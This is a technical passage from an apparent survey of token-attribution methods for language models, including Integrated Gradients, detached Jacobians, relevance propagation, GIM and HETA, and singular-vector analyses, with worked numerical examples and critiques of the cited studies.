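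Some papers use the same name for a different quantity. In their benchmarks, Liu and colleagues multiply the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and take the length of the result, $\lVert x_t \odot g_t \rVert_2$. For $x_t = (2, 2)$ and $g_t = (1, -1)$, the coordinates cancel in the dot product, giving 0, but this length is 2.83. The length also depends on the coordinate system. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the vectors into $(2.83, 0)$ and $(0, -1.41)$, and the length becomes 0. The rotation doesn't change what the model computes, so it's unclear what the 2.83 measures.

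Both versions still use the slope at a single point, so on the earlier $\tanh$ example they give 0.03, far below the actual drop of 0.995.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced in 2017, was designed to avoid this failure. It moves in a straight line from a baseline $X'$, usually all zeros, to the real input $X$, and averages the gradient along the way:

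$$\mathrm{IG}_t = (x_t - x'_t) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} F\big(X' + \alpha (X - X')\big)\, d\alpha$$

Its main attraction is that the scores add up. By the chain rule, the rate at which $F$ changes along the line is the dot product of $X - X'$ with the gradient at that point. Integrating this rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change in $F$, so

$$\sum_t \sum_k \mathrm{IG}_{t,k} = F(X) - F(X')$$

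For $\tanh$ with a baseline of 0, the score at $x = 3$ is 0.995, because the integral includes the steep part of the curve, which the slope at 3 does not reflect.

A program replaces the integral with a sum over a few points, so the scores add up only approximately. Liu and colleagues used 20 points, at $\alpha = 0.05, 0.10, \dots, 1$. The same points give 0.92 on the $\tanh$ example. To match their other scores, they used the length of each token's vector $\mathrm{IG}_t$ instead of the sum of its coordinates, and these lengths don't add up to any particular total.

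The property fixes only the total of the scores, not how it is divided among the tokens, and the total depends on the baseline. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* gives an example in which Integrated Gradients returns zero for both inputs of a function that depends on them. The function is $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, the input is $(0, 0)$ and the baseline is $(-1, -1)$. The function is zero everywhere on the line between these points, so both scores are zero, although moving $x_1$ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1. The output is the same at the baseline and the input, so there is no difference for the scores to explain. HETA presents the zero scores as a failure of Integrated Gradients, but the problem is the user's choice of baseline, which doesn't correspond to the question they care about.

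For language models, the more serious problem is the integration path. Liu and colleagues examined it in LLaMA-3.2 1B, using a prompt that has the model predict whether a person is "liberal". The plain gradient of the "liberal" logit was largest at the word "Columbia". Integrated Gradients gave much higher scores to tokens near the start of the text.

To find out why, they plotted the length of each token's gradient at several points along the path:

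- **Near the empty input**, at $\alpha \approx 0.01$, the earliest tokens dominated, and the scores fell off roughly exponentially with position. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the attention sink. The gradients here were also large, so this stretch of the path had a disproportionate effect on the average.
- **Midway**, function words such as "and" often scored highest.
- **At the real input**, where $\alpha = 1$, the gradient is the same as the plain one by definition.

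Normalisation may explain part of the first result. Shrinking every embedding makes the first layer more sensitive to changes of a fixed size, for the reason given above, until the small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero dominates the denominator.

Liu and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients obscures the "semantically decisive" token, "Columbia". This is a judgement about plausibility. A human reader would pick "Columbia", and so does the plain gradient, but neither fact shows that the model relies on it more than on the early tokens. Its low rank under Integrated Gradients is therefore weak evidence against the method. To test the model's reliance on "Columbia", one would have to replace it with the name of another university, perhaps one with a different reputation, and measure how the logit changes.

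Their better argument is that a sentence whose embeddings are scaled to a hundredth, or even half, of their usual size is an off-distribution input, so the gradients there have the same validity problem as perturbation methods. In 2021, Soumya Sanyal and Xiang Ren proposed a variant whose path runs through points close to the embeddings of real words. This brings each vector closer to the embeddings the model was trained on, although the sequence of words along the path may still make no sense.

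Each point on the path needs its own forward and backward pass, so Integrated Gradients with 20 points takes about 20 times as much computation as a plain gradient. In Liu and colleagues' removal tests, it usually did no better than their own methods, but it clearly beat them in one of twelve settings.

### The detached Jacobian

In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) changes the derivative to get scores that add up using only the real input. In most open models, each operation has the form $A(x)\,x$, where $A(x)$ is a matrix that depends on the input $x$. Golden runs the model as usual, fixes each $A(x)$ at the value it took during that run, and differentiates only the remaining $x$. The result is called the detached Jacobian because the software detaches $A(x)$ from the gradient computation. Three kinds of operation need this treatment.

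1. **Normalisation** divides a vector by a measure of its size, $x / r(x)$. Golden treats $r(x)$ as a constant.
2. **Gates** in the small networks multiply a number by a factor that depends on it. The function SiLU, also called Swish, is $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid. Golden treats $\sigma(x)$ as a constant.
3. **Attention** adds up value vectors, $\sum_s a_s W_V x_s$, with weights $a_s$ that depend on the whole text. Golden treats the weights as constants.

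Everything else in the model is matrix multiplication and addition. If the matrices come without added bias terms, as in many open models, the whole computation becomes linear, and it rebuilds the final hidden state from the embeddings:

$$y = \sum_{t} J_t^{+} x_t$$

Here $J_t^{+}$ is the detached Jacobian for token $t$. Multiplying both sides by $w^{\mathsf T}$, a word's row of $W$, expresses that word's logit as a sum of signed contributions, $w^{\mathsf T} J_t^{+} x_t$, one per token. For one logit, this takes a single modified backward pass. Computing the full matrices takes more computation. Golden reports that it takes around 10 seconds for an eight-token text in Llama 3.2 3B on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. With the full matrices, one can also study their singular vectors, which Golden decodes into words.

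Golden tested the reconstruction on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, with prompts such as "The bridge out of Marin is the". At double precision, the relative error was below $10^{-13}$. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reports errors of around $10^{-6}$ at single precision and $10^{-3}$ at half precision, so the remaining error appears to come from rounding. The product of the ordinary Jacobian and the same embeddings was far from the output.

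Normalisation alone shows why multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input doesn't reproduce the output. If $x = (3, 4)$, its root mean square is 3.54 and the normalised output is $(0.85, 1.13)$. Scaling $x$ by any positive number leaves this output unchanged, so the derivative in the direction of $x$ is zero, and the ordinary Jacobian multiplied by $x$ is $(0, 0)$. The frozen version treats the factor $1/3.54$ as a constant, and multiplying $x$ by it gives back $(0.85, 1.13)$.

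The SiLU function makes the difference between the two derivatives especially clear. At $x = -1.278$, the sigmoid is 0.218 and the output is $-1.278 \times 0.218 = -0.278$. By the product rule, the true derivative is

$$\sigma(x)\big(1 + x(1 - \sigma(x))\big) = 0.218 \times (1 - 1.278 \times 0.782) \approx 0$$

The curve is at its lowest point, so a tiny change in the input barely changes the output. But the frozen gain is 0.218, and multiplying the input by it gives the output of $-0.278$ exactly.

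The frozen gain does not correctly predict how the output changes with the input. If the gain stayed fixed, lowering $x$ by 1, to $-2.278$, would lower the output to $-0.496$. The output actually rises to $-0.212$, because the sigmoid changes too. Golden says that the detached Jacobian reconstructs the output only at the input where it was computed, not at nearby inputs. The ordinary Jacobian describes how the output would respond to a small change, while the detached one describes how the output breaks down into parts, given the gates and attention weights that this text produced. A token can therefore have a large share of the output and no local influence on it, or the reverse.

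The reconstruction error of $10^{-13}$ is also less impressive than it looks. For any nonzero input vector $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $y x^{\mathsf T} / \lVert x \rVert_2^2$ maps $x$ exactly to $y$, regardless of what the model computed. Golden's matrices are more informative because they follow the model's own operations, but those operations don't determine a unique matrix either.

In Llama models, each small network multiplies two numbers, $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)\,b$, where $a$ and $b$ are both linear functions of the residual stream. In the earlier version, Golden freezes $\mathrm{SiLU}(a)$ and lets $b$ vary. With $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, the output is $1.76 \times 3 = 5.28$, and $b$ gets all the credit. Since $\mathrm{SiLU}(a) = a\,\sigma(a)$, one could just as well freeze $\sigma(a)\,b$ and let $a$ vary. The output is then $2.64 \times 2 = 5.28$, and $a$ gets all the credit. If $a$ carries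 information from one word and $b$ from another, the two rules credit different words even though both reconstruct the output perfectly.

Freezing attention has a more predictable effect. Some tokens influence where a head attends, and others supply the content it copies. When the attention weights are held constant, a token gets credit only for the content it supplies. In an instruction such as "repeat the third word", the word "third" might affect the answer mainly by directing attention, and the detached Jacobian would omit that part of its contribution. This matters for questions about meaning, since directing attention may be how the meaning of "third" affects the answer.

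### Relevance propagation

Researchers froze parts of networks long before the detached Jacobian. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2015, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, every input gets a share of the score proportional to its contribution, and the shares should add up to the amount passed back. For a purely linear layer, this is the same as input times gradient.

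The difficulty is in the nonlinear parts, which versions of LRP handle differently. As Edin and colleagues explain, TransformerLRP treats the normalisation factor and the attention weights as constants. Golden does the same. AttnLRP, by Reduan Achtibat and colleagues (2024), also passes relevance back through the attention weights, so a token can get credit for its effect on those weights.

AttnLRP therefore needs a rule for products, such as an attention weight times a value. Take $F = ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$, so the output is 6. The derivative with respect to $a$ is 3, and multiplying it by $a$ gives a score of 6. The score for $b$ is also 6, so the scores add up to 12, twice the output. AttnLRP divides the gradient by the number of factors, here 2, so each factor gets 3. Achtibat and colleagues justify the rule with a Taylor expansion and with Shapley values, a method from game theory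 for dividing a joint payoff.

The table shows the scores under each rule for the SiLU example and this product. The last row is the actual loss from setting the input to zero.

| Rule | SiLU at $x = -1.278$ | Factor $a = 2$ | Factor $b = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Input times gradient | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | −0.278 | 3 | 3 |
| Detached, with the gate or $a$ frozen | −0.278 | 0 | 6 |
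| AttnLRP | −0.278 | 3 | 3 |
| Loss when the input becomes zero | −0.278 | 6 | 6 |

For the product, no scores can both predict the effect of removing a single factor and add up to the output. Removing either factor loses the whole output of 6, so predicting the removals requires a score of 6 for each, which adds up to 12. Input times gradient predicts the removals correctly here, although it is wrong for SiLU, while Integrated Gradients and AttnLRP give scores that add up to the output. Whenever tokens interact, a user has to decide which property matters more.

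### GIM and self-repair in attention

The opposite problem arises when two positions hold the same information. Removing either one may change nothing, because the model can get the information from the other. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair, and Edin and colleagues found a form of it inside the attention softmax.

In their example, a head gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values it reads there are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If someone removes the first position's attention score (the number that goes into the softmax), the second position takes over the missing weight, because the weights must still sum to one. The output therefore stays at 1 unless the second position's score is removed too.

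Gradients have the same blind spot. If position $j$ has weight $s_j$ and value $V_j$, and the output is $o = \sum_k s_k V_k$, then the derivative with respect to its attention score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial a_j} = s_j\,(V_j - o)$$

When all the positions with much weight have about the same value, $o$ is close to that value too, and the derivative is close to zero. Backpropagation then passes almost nothing back through the keys and queries that produced the scores, so any token that helped the head find these positions looks unimportant.

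Edin and colleagues' method, called Gradient Interaction Modifications or GIM, leaves the model's forward pass alone and changes three things in the backward pass:

1. **It recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature**, which makes the attention weights more even. They use a temperature of 2.
2. **It freezes the normalisation factor**, as Golden and TransformerLRP do.
3. **It halves the gradient at products**, following AttnLRP. The products are attention weights times values, queries times keys, and the two branches of the small network.

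A small change to their example shows what the first step does. If the weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, the output is 0.98 and the formula gives the first score a derivative of $0.49 \times 0.02 \approx 0.010$. At a temperature of 2, the weights become about 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092, and the same formula gives 0.042, about four times as much. (A strict derivative at that temperature would have another factor of one half.) The result is larger because the third position, which has a different value, now has more weight. If every position with noticeable weight had the same value, the derivative would still be close to zero at the higher temperature.

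Self-repair occurs in real models. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, Edin and colleagues found that removing a head's two largest attention scores at once had a consistently larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

They then tested GIM on seven models and six datasets by replacing tokens with spaces. Comprehensiveness is the average relative drop in the output as the highest-ranked tokens go first, and sufficiency is the drop when the lowest-ranked ones go first. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on FEVER, a dataset of factual claims to verify, the results were:

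| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| TransformerLRP | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| AttnLRP | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| GIM | 0.62 | 0.26 |

GIM had the best scores in most combinations of model and dataset, but its lead over AttnLRP was often small, and AttnLRP sometimes did better. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on the same dataset, for example, AttnLRP scored 0.61 on comprehensiveness and GIM scored 0.51. The big improvement over input times gradient came largely from freezing the normalisation and halving the products, which worked much better together than separately. The higher temperature improved the scores further for most models but sometimes hurt Qwen2.5 1.5B. That model's gradients were about a hundred times larger than the others', but Edin and colleagues couldn't show that this was the cause. They also acknowledge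 that the temperature changes the gradients in other ways, so the gain may not come from correcting self-repair. They chose the temperature using Gemma-2 2B on two of the six datasets, so the results for that model on those datasets aren't a fully independent test.

Whether GIM's correction is right depends on what we want a score to predict. Edin and colleagues borrow an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal. Taking away one shot wouldn't have saved the prisoner, but they argue that both soldiers are responsible. By the same reasoning, both duplicate positions deserve credit. High scores for both would fail the agreement condition for single removals, because removing one position changes nothing, but would pass it for joint removals. The comprehensiveness test removes tokens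 cumulatively, so it rewards high scores for both.

### HETA and second derivatives

Self-repair is one reason for a gradient near zero. HETA addresses the more general worry that the target can be flat at the input and still change a great deal further away. It adds information about curvature, and combines three quantities for each token:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_t = M_t\,(\beta S_t + \gamma I_t)$$

$M_t$ follows attention backwards through the layers from the position that makes the prediction, weighting each step by the size of the vectors the heads copy. The resulting values sum to one over the tokens. $S_t$ measures curvature, and $I_t$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token. $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both default to 0.5.

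The curvature comes from the Hessian of the target word's log-probability. This matrix is too large to write out, but software can multiply it by a vector without constructing it. Let $H_{tt}$ be the block of second derivatives that involves only token $t$'s own embedding, and let $r_1, \dots, r_m$ be random vectors of plus and minus ones. HETA estimates

$$S_t \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert H_{tt}\, r_k \rVert_1$$

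In the SiLU example, the slope at $x = -1.278$ is zero but the second derivative is 0.218, so the curvature term captures an effect of the input that the plain gradient misses.

In a flat region, however, the second derivative vanishes along with the first. HETA motivates its method with the function $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at the origin, where all the second derivatives are zero. It also cites the smooth function $\log(1 + e^z)$ for very negative $z$. At $z = -10$, the slope and the second derivative are both about 0.00005. For $\tanh$ at $x = 3$, the first derivative alone predicts that setting $x$ to zero will lower the output by 0.03. Adding the second derivative raises the predicted drop to 0.12, which is still far too small. In these cases only the masking term $I_t$ would detect the token's effect, because it is computed by making a large change and running the model again.

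The formula also leaves out interactions between tokens, even though HETA presents the curvature term as a way to capture them. In the product $ab$, the second derivatives with respect to $a$ alone and $b$ alone are both zero. The interaction is in the mixed derivative, which is outside both tokens' own blocks.

HETA's component tests suggest that curvature helps but shouldn't be used alone. In one test, the researchers patched vectors inside the model and checked whether the five highest-ranked tokens included any of the real evidence. The full method succeeded in 86% of cases, compared with 77% without curvature, 73% without the masking term and 70% without the attention term. Scores based on curvature alone were unstable. When the researchers rewrote sentences from active to passive, the rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.54, compared with 0.91 for the full method.

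The results of HETA's test of alignment with the relevant passage are also hard to interpret. The test adds up the scores on evidence that GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked as necessary and subtracts the scores on an irrelevant passage. The scores sum to 1, so the result can't exceed 1, but the reported values for HETA run from 4.25 to 5.10. Rescaling may explain this. Even with the scale corrected, agreement with labels from other language models would be evidence of plausibility.

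The method reportedly took 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, or less than half a second per text, with the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on one Nvidia A100 graphics card. By a rough count of operations, masking each of the 512 tokens in turn would take at least several seconds per text at the card's peak speed, so the reported time probably doesn't include a separate full pass for every token. It is therefore worth timing the method before using it. Replacing the second derivatives with squared gradients cut the reported time to 240 seconds but gave somewhat worse results in the removal tests.

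## How singular values and vectors shape the scores

The ordinary and detached Jacobians both give each token a matrix, which the influence score reduces to one number. A matrix can stretch some directions far more than others, so a token may score high because of one strong direction that has little to do with the chosen target. The singular value decomposition separates these directions.

### The score as a sum over directions

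The decomposition writes a token's Jacobian as a set of input directions, output directions and gains:

$$J_t = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i r_i^{\mathsf T}$$

The $r_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the embedding space, and the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of the final hidden state. A small nudge along $r_i$ moves the hidden state along $u_i$, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ is the gain. By convention, $\sigma_1$ is the largest. (The letter $u$ stood for the eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix $F$ earlier. In what follows, those are $f_i$.)

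Projecting the Jacobian onto the target direction $v$ gives

$$v^{\mathsf T} J_t = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v \cdot u_i)\, r_i^{\mathsf T}$$

Because the $r_i$ are perpendicular and have length 1, the squared length of this vector is the sum of its squared coefficients:

$$\text{Influence}_t^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(v \cdot u_i)^2$$

Each term is a squared gain times a squared overlap with the target. A direction with ten times the gain of another contributes as much with a tenth of the overlap.

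Without a target, the Frobenius norm, $\lVert J_t \rVert_F = \sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$, still measures the size of the whole matrix. If $v$ is a random unit vector, each squared overlap averages $1/d_{\text{model}}$, so the squared score averages $\lVert J_t \rVert_F^2 / d_{\text{model}}$. Ranking tokens by this norm therefore ranks them by how strongly they affect a random target on average.

### A function word with one strong direction

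Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional hidden state favours generic continuations such as "the" and "of", and the second separates continuations by meaning. A text contains a function word and a content word, with Jacobians

$$J_{\text{function}} = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{content}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Score | Function word | Content word |
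|---|---|---|
| Full matrix norm | 10.0 | 2.2 |
| Target $v = (0.5, 0.87)$ | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Target $v = (0, 1)$ | 0.1 | 2 |

The target in the second row lies mostly along the meaning axis, but the function word still ranks first by a wide margin. For a target of length 1, the function word ranks first whenever the target's first coordinate is larger than about 0.20. At 0.20, only 4% of the target's squared length is on the generic axis.

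Contrasting the target word with a foil can remove this overlap. If the target's row of $W$ is $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the foil's is $(0.5, -0.13)$, their difference is $(0, 1)$, and the content word ranks first.

The score of 5.0 is still correct as a measure of sensitivity, but it isn't evidence that the model used the function word's meaning.

Singular values also depend on the choice of coordinates, so a claim that one direction dominates a Jacobian holds only for a particular choice. Suppose the first coordinate of $y$ includes a learned gain of 10 from the final rescaling. Moving that gain into $W$ changes no predictions. The Jacobians become $\mathrm{diag}(1,\, 0.1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\, 2)$, and the target becomes $(5, 0.87)$. The logit scores are still 5.0 and 1.8, but the full norms are now 1.0 and 2.0, which ranks the content word first.

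### Singular vectors of detached Jacobians

Golden decomposed the detached Jacobians, with their frozen gates and attention weights, of 100 short phrases. The summary measure was the stable rank:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

The stable rank is 1 when a single direction has all the gain and $d_{\text{model}}$ when all directions have equal gain. At the first token, it averaged 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. When the stable rank is 1.01, the squared gains of all the other directions add up to 1% of the leading direction's squared gain. The leading direction then contributes most of the squared score for any unit target whose overlap with $u_1$ is above 0.1.

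Golden translated each output direction into words by multiplying it by $W$ and listing the tokens with the highest values. For each input direction, Golden listed the tokens with the most similar embeddings. The test sentence was "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B would most likely continue with "most". The output directions decoded to candidates such as "most" and "first". The input directions decoded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that had no clear connection to the sentence.

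Golden got similar results with the same sentence in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models' output directions decoded to words about bridges and local geography, particularly the Golden Gate Bridge. In every model, the largest singular values were at the first token.

The leading direction was often generic. For the phrase "To see", it decoded to "the", "a", "this" and "an" in Qwen, and to a similar list in Llama. The second direction tended to be more specific. For "Will break", it decoded to "confidentiality" and "promises" in Llama, and to "ties" and "neck" in Qwen. Golden suggests that the leading direction sets up grammar and likely continuations, and that later directions add meaning.

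The leading direction for the function word above was also generic. But Golden counts only 21 of the 100 phrases where both models had common grammatical words in the leading direction. In the bridge sentence, the leading direction often included words about the topic too.

### Directions that change the probabilities

The singular values of $J_t$ measure how far a token can move the hidden state. How much that movement changes the prediction depends on the Fisher matrix $F$. Liu and colleagues measured the spectrum of $F$ in LLaMA-3.2 1B on 1,000 passages from LAMBADA, a set of stories whose last word is hard to guess without the wider context. On average, the leading direction held about 37% of the total sensitivity and the top ten held about 65%. Getting close to 100% took more than about 1,000 of the 2,048 directions.

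Fisher Scope keeps only the leading direction, so it ignores most of the sensitivity. Liu and colleagues also tried 4, 16, 64 and 256 directions and compared the results by AOPC, which summarises how much removing the top-ranked tokens lowers the correct word's log-probability. Even 256 directions brought only marginal gains.

They conclude that one direction is enough. The spectrum of $J_t$ suggests another possible explanation. Combining the two decompositions gives

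$$\mathrm{tr}(J_t^{\mathsf T} F J_t) = \sum_i \sum_k \lambda_i\, \sigma_k^2\,(f_i \cdot u_k)^2$$

Suppose every token's Jacobian has only one strong direction, and the output direction $u_1$ is the same for all of them. Each token's total is then its own $\sigma_1^2$ times the factor $\sum_i \lambda_i (f_i \cdot u_1)^2$, which is the same for every token. Using 256 Fisher directions instead of one changes this factor but not the ranking. Almost any other target, even one unrelated to the prediction, would give the same ranking.

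Liu and colleagues found that Fisher Scope, which doesn't use the correct word, had an AOPC of −1.32 on these passages, compared with −1.30 for Semantic Scope, which does. More negative is better, and removing random tokens gave −0.26. They explain the result by saying that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on, but a strong output direction shared by all the tokens would produce the same result.

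The tokens can't all share exactly one direction, because the target sometimes changes the map, as it did for the early numbers in the forecasting example. Scoring tokens with random target directions would be a useful further test. If those scores did nearly as well in the removal test, the choice of target would matter little. Removing random tokens, as Liu and colleagues did, doesn't show whether the choice of target matters.

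### What eigenvalues add

Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors, not whether it rotates them. For example, the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and a 90-degree rotation of the plane both have singular values of 1 and 1. The identity's eigenvalues are both 1, while the rotation's are $i$ and $-i$, a complex pair that indicates rotation.

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) looked for this kind of rotation in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They differentiated each layer's output with respect to its input, averaged the Jacobians over 1,000 text samples, and found that about 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs. They argue that earlier studies, including Golden's, missed the rotation because those studies used singular values.

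The 98% is less informative than it looks, because a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers has about $\sqrt{2 \times 4096/\pi} \approx 51$ real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex. The singular values alone don't preserve the rotation, but a complete singular value decomposition does, because the singular values and the input and output vectors together rebuild the whole matrix.

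Another of their measures, which is more informative, compares the 64 input directions that a layer amplifies most with the matching output directions. The overlap is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for random directions. In Llama, it rose from about 0.04 in layer 2 to about 0.70 in layer 29, so early layers turn the inputs they amplify most in quite different directions. This makes it risky to decode an early vector as though it would reach the output unchanged. The rise in later layers comes mostly from the residual connection, which copies a layer's input to its output. Without that connection, the overlap stayed below about 0.20 in every layer.

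Eigenvalues can also miss something that singular values show. Consider

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, which suggests that the matrix shrinks things, but it turns $(0, 1)$ into $(10, 0.5)$. Mathematicians call such a matrix non-normal. Fernando and Guitchounts wrote each layer's Jacobian as $Q(\Lambda + N)Q^*$, where $Q$ is unitary, $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues and $N$ holds the non-normal part. They then multiplied the layers' matrices together and estimated how many directions still had appreciable gain. Their measure, the effective rank, is

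$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

For Llama, the effective rank was 7.1. Removing $N$ while keeping the same eigenvalues raised it to 45.4, and doubling $N$ lowered it to 2.5. So much of the concentration in a few directions comes from $N$, the part that the eigenvalues don't describe. Training also adds to the concentration. In OLMo, the effective rank across all the layers fell from about 326 at random initialisation to about 42 at the end of pretraining.

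Fernando and Guitchounts object that detached Jacobians are only approximate linearisations, because they freeze the nonlinear factors. The objection is right if the question is how a small change spreads through the model, as the SiLU example showed. A detached Jacobian and an ordinary one may have different spectra.

Their own matrices have a different limitation. They passed the last token's vector through an isolated copy of each layer, with no other tokens present. Attention then had only one position to attend to, so these Jacobians don't include the influence of one token on another. But $J_t$ consists entirely of that influence for every token except the last.

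Golden includes the context but freezes the factors, while Fernando and Guitchounts differentiate the factors but leave out the context. Both find a few dominant directions, so the ordinary $J_t$ probably has few as well, though neither measures it. Their numbers also aren't directly comparable. The content word's matrix above, for example, has a stable rank of 1.25 but an effective rank of 1.65.

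### From readable directions to meaning

A token's score does not necessarily reflect its meaning, even if its strongest directions decode to "bridge" and "Golden". Golden's tables include an example involving the first token, which in Llama models marks the beginning of the text. On the bridge sentence, this marker's leading output direction at layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B decoded to "toll", "San", "bridge", "exit", "Bay" and "Golden", among other tokens.

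The marker is the same for every text, so these words must come from the rest of the sentence, which determined the gates and attention weights that the detached Jacobian holds fixed. A token can therefore have large singular values and sensible decoded words without contributing any meaning of its own.

The decoded lists are also easy to over-interpret. In Qwen 3 14B, the third direction for the word "out" decoded to "Kuwait", "Nile", "Edmonton", "Saskatchewan" and "Tulsa" at layer 33. Golden describes these as places with notable bridges. At layer 29, the third direction decoded to "Saddam", "Mosul", "Elvis", "metaphor" and "incident", which would have suited a text about war roughly as well. Other lists contain tokens such as "uluk", "dealloc" and "GetEnumerator". In a fairer test, people would match each list to one of several prompts, with lists from random directions mixed in.

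Decoding a direction by multiplying it by $W$ also favours tokens with long rows. Suppose the direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the row for "bridge" is $(0.9, 1.2)$ and the row for "of" is $(4, 1)$. The row for "bridge" points exactly along the direction, but "of" scores 3.2 and "bridge" only 1.5. This may be why some of the grammatical words appear in the leading directions.

The sign of a singular vector is also arbitrary. Flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $r_i$ leaves the Jacobian unchanged but swaps the lists of highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. For the detached Jacobian, the sign can be fixed by requiring $r_i \cdot x_t$ to be positive.

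A direction's contribution depends on the input embedding $x_t$ as well as its singular value. In the detached Jacobian, direction $i$ adds $\sigma_i\,(r_i \cdot x_t)\,u_i$ to the output. If the embedding has almost no component along $r_i$, the direction adds almost nothing, even if $\sigma_i$ is large. The same applies to a word swap under the ordinary Jacobian, with $x'_t - x_t$ in place of $x_t$.

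Golden also tried an intervention that computes a detached Jacobian at an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", multiplies it by the embeddings of another text, and mixes the result into the model's activations. After "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, while Llama 3.1 8B described the bridge as a hiking trail in the Grand Canyon. Golden presents these results as validation that the detached Jacobian captures semantic representations.

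The experiment suggests that these matrices can push a model toward a topic. But a matrix with one dominant direction sends almost every input to a multiple of $u_1$, so applying it would be much like adding a fixed "Golden Gate Bridge" vector, whatever the new text was. The published results are three examples from a pilot, without a comparison to such a vector. They also don't test whether the scores of individual input words follow those words' meanings.

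### Checks on a ranking

A few checks can show how much a ranking depends on the strongest directions. They are proposals, not established tests.

1. **Drop the leading directions that the tokens share.** Add up $C = \sum_t J_t J_t^{\mathsf T}$ over the tokens and put its top $k$ eigenvectors in the columns of a matrix $U_k$. Then replace $v$ with $v - U_k U_k^{\mathsf T} v$ and compute the scores as usual, which takes one backward pass once $U_k$ is known.
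2. **Rescale instead of dropping.** Replacing $v$ with $C^{-1/2} v$ reduces the weight of strong directions but keeps some of their contribution.
3. **Compare with random targets.** Divide each token's score by its root-mean-square score over many random directions. A high ratio means that the token affects this target more than it affects targets in general.

Finding the leading directions takes the most computation. Golden used Lanczos iteration to find the top 16 singular vectors in Gemma 3 4B for texts of up to 100 tokens without building the full matrices. A similar method should work for $C$.

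For the function word and the content word, with $v = (0.5, 0.87)$ and $k = 1$, the checks give:

| Score | Function word | Content word |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| Shared leading direction dropped | 0.09 | 1.74 |
| Each token's own leading direction dropped | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Rescaled | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Divided by the score for random targets | 0.71 | 1.15 |

The third row shows why we should drop the same directions for every token. The content word's own strongest direction is the meaning axis, so dropping it removes most of what we want to measure.

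Differences between the rows of randomly chosen vocabulary words make better random targets than arbitrary random vectors. Moving the final gains into $W$ doesn't change the scores for these differences.

All these checks rank the content word first because the example places meaning on the weaker axis. In a real model, the strongest direction may carry the answer itself, as when the leading direction decoded to "most", the word the model predicted. Dropping that direction could then remove the relevant evidence. Choosing the ranking that looks more sensible would also be a judgement of plausibility.

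It is better to report the original ranking alongside the altered ones, with their rank correlation and the tokens that entered or left the top ten. If random targets produce nearly the same top ten, the map mostly shows which tokens the model is sensitive to in general. If dropping a few directions reorders the tokens, one can replace the tokens whose rank changed and check which ranking better predicts the change in the target.

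## How token type and position shape the scores

A few strong directions can give a token a high score whatever the target is. Some tokens might therefore score high in almost every text just because they are commas or rare words, or because they come first or last. Several studies have measured how scores vary with word class and position, but they used different methods and models, and their results partly conflict. Even a consistent pattern could come from either the method or the model.

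### Text without a signal

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for bias by training models on data with nothing to learn. They generated sequences of 20 tokens with random labels and trained two classifiers on them, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, using ten random seeds for each. One dataset contained a mix of "table", "the" and full stops, another contained only full stops and commas, and a third contained a shuffled set of different punctuation marks. They then recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest in each of 1,000 test sequences.

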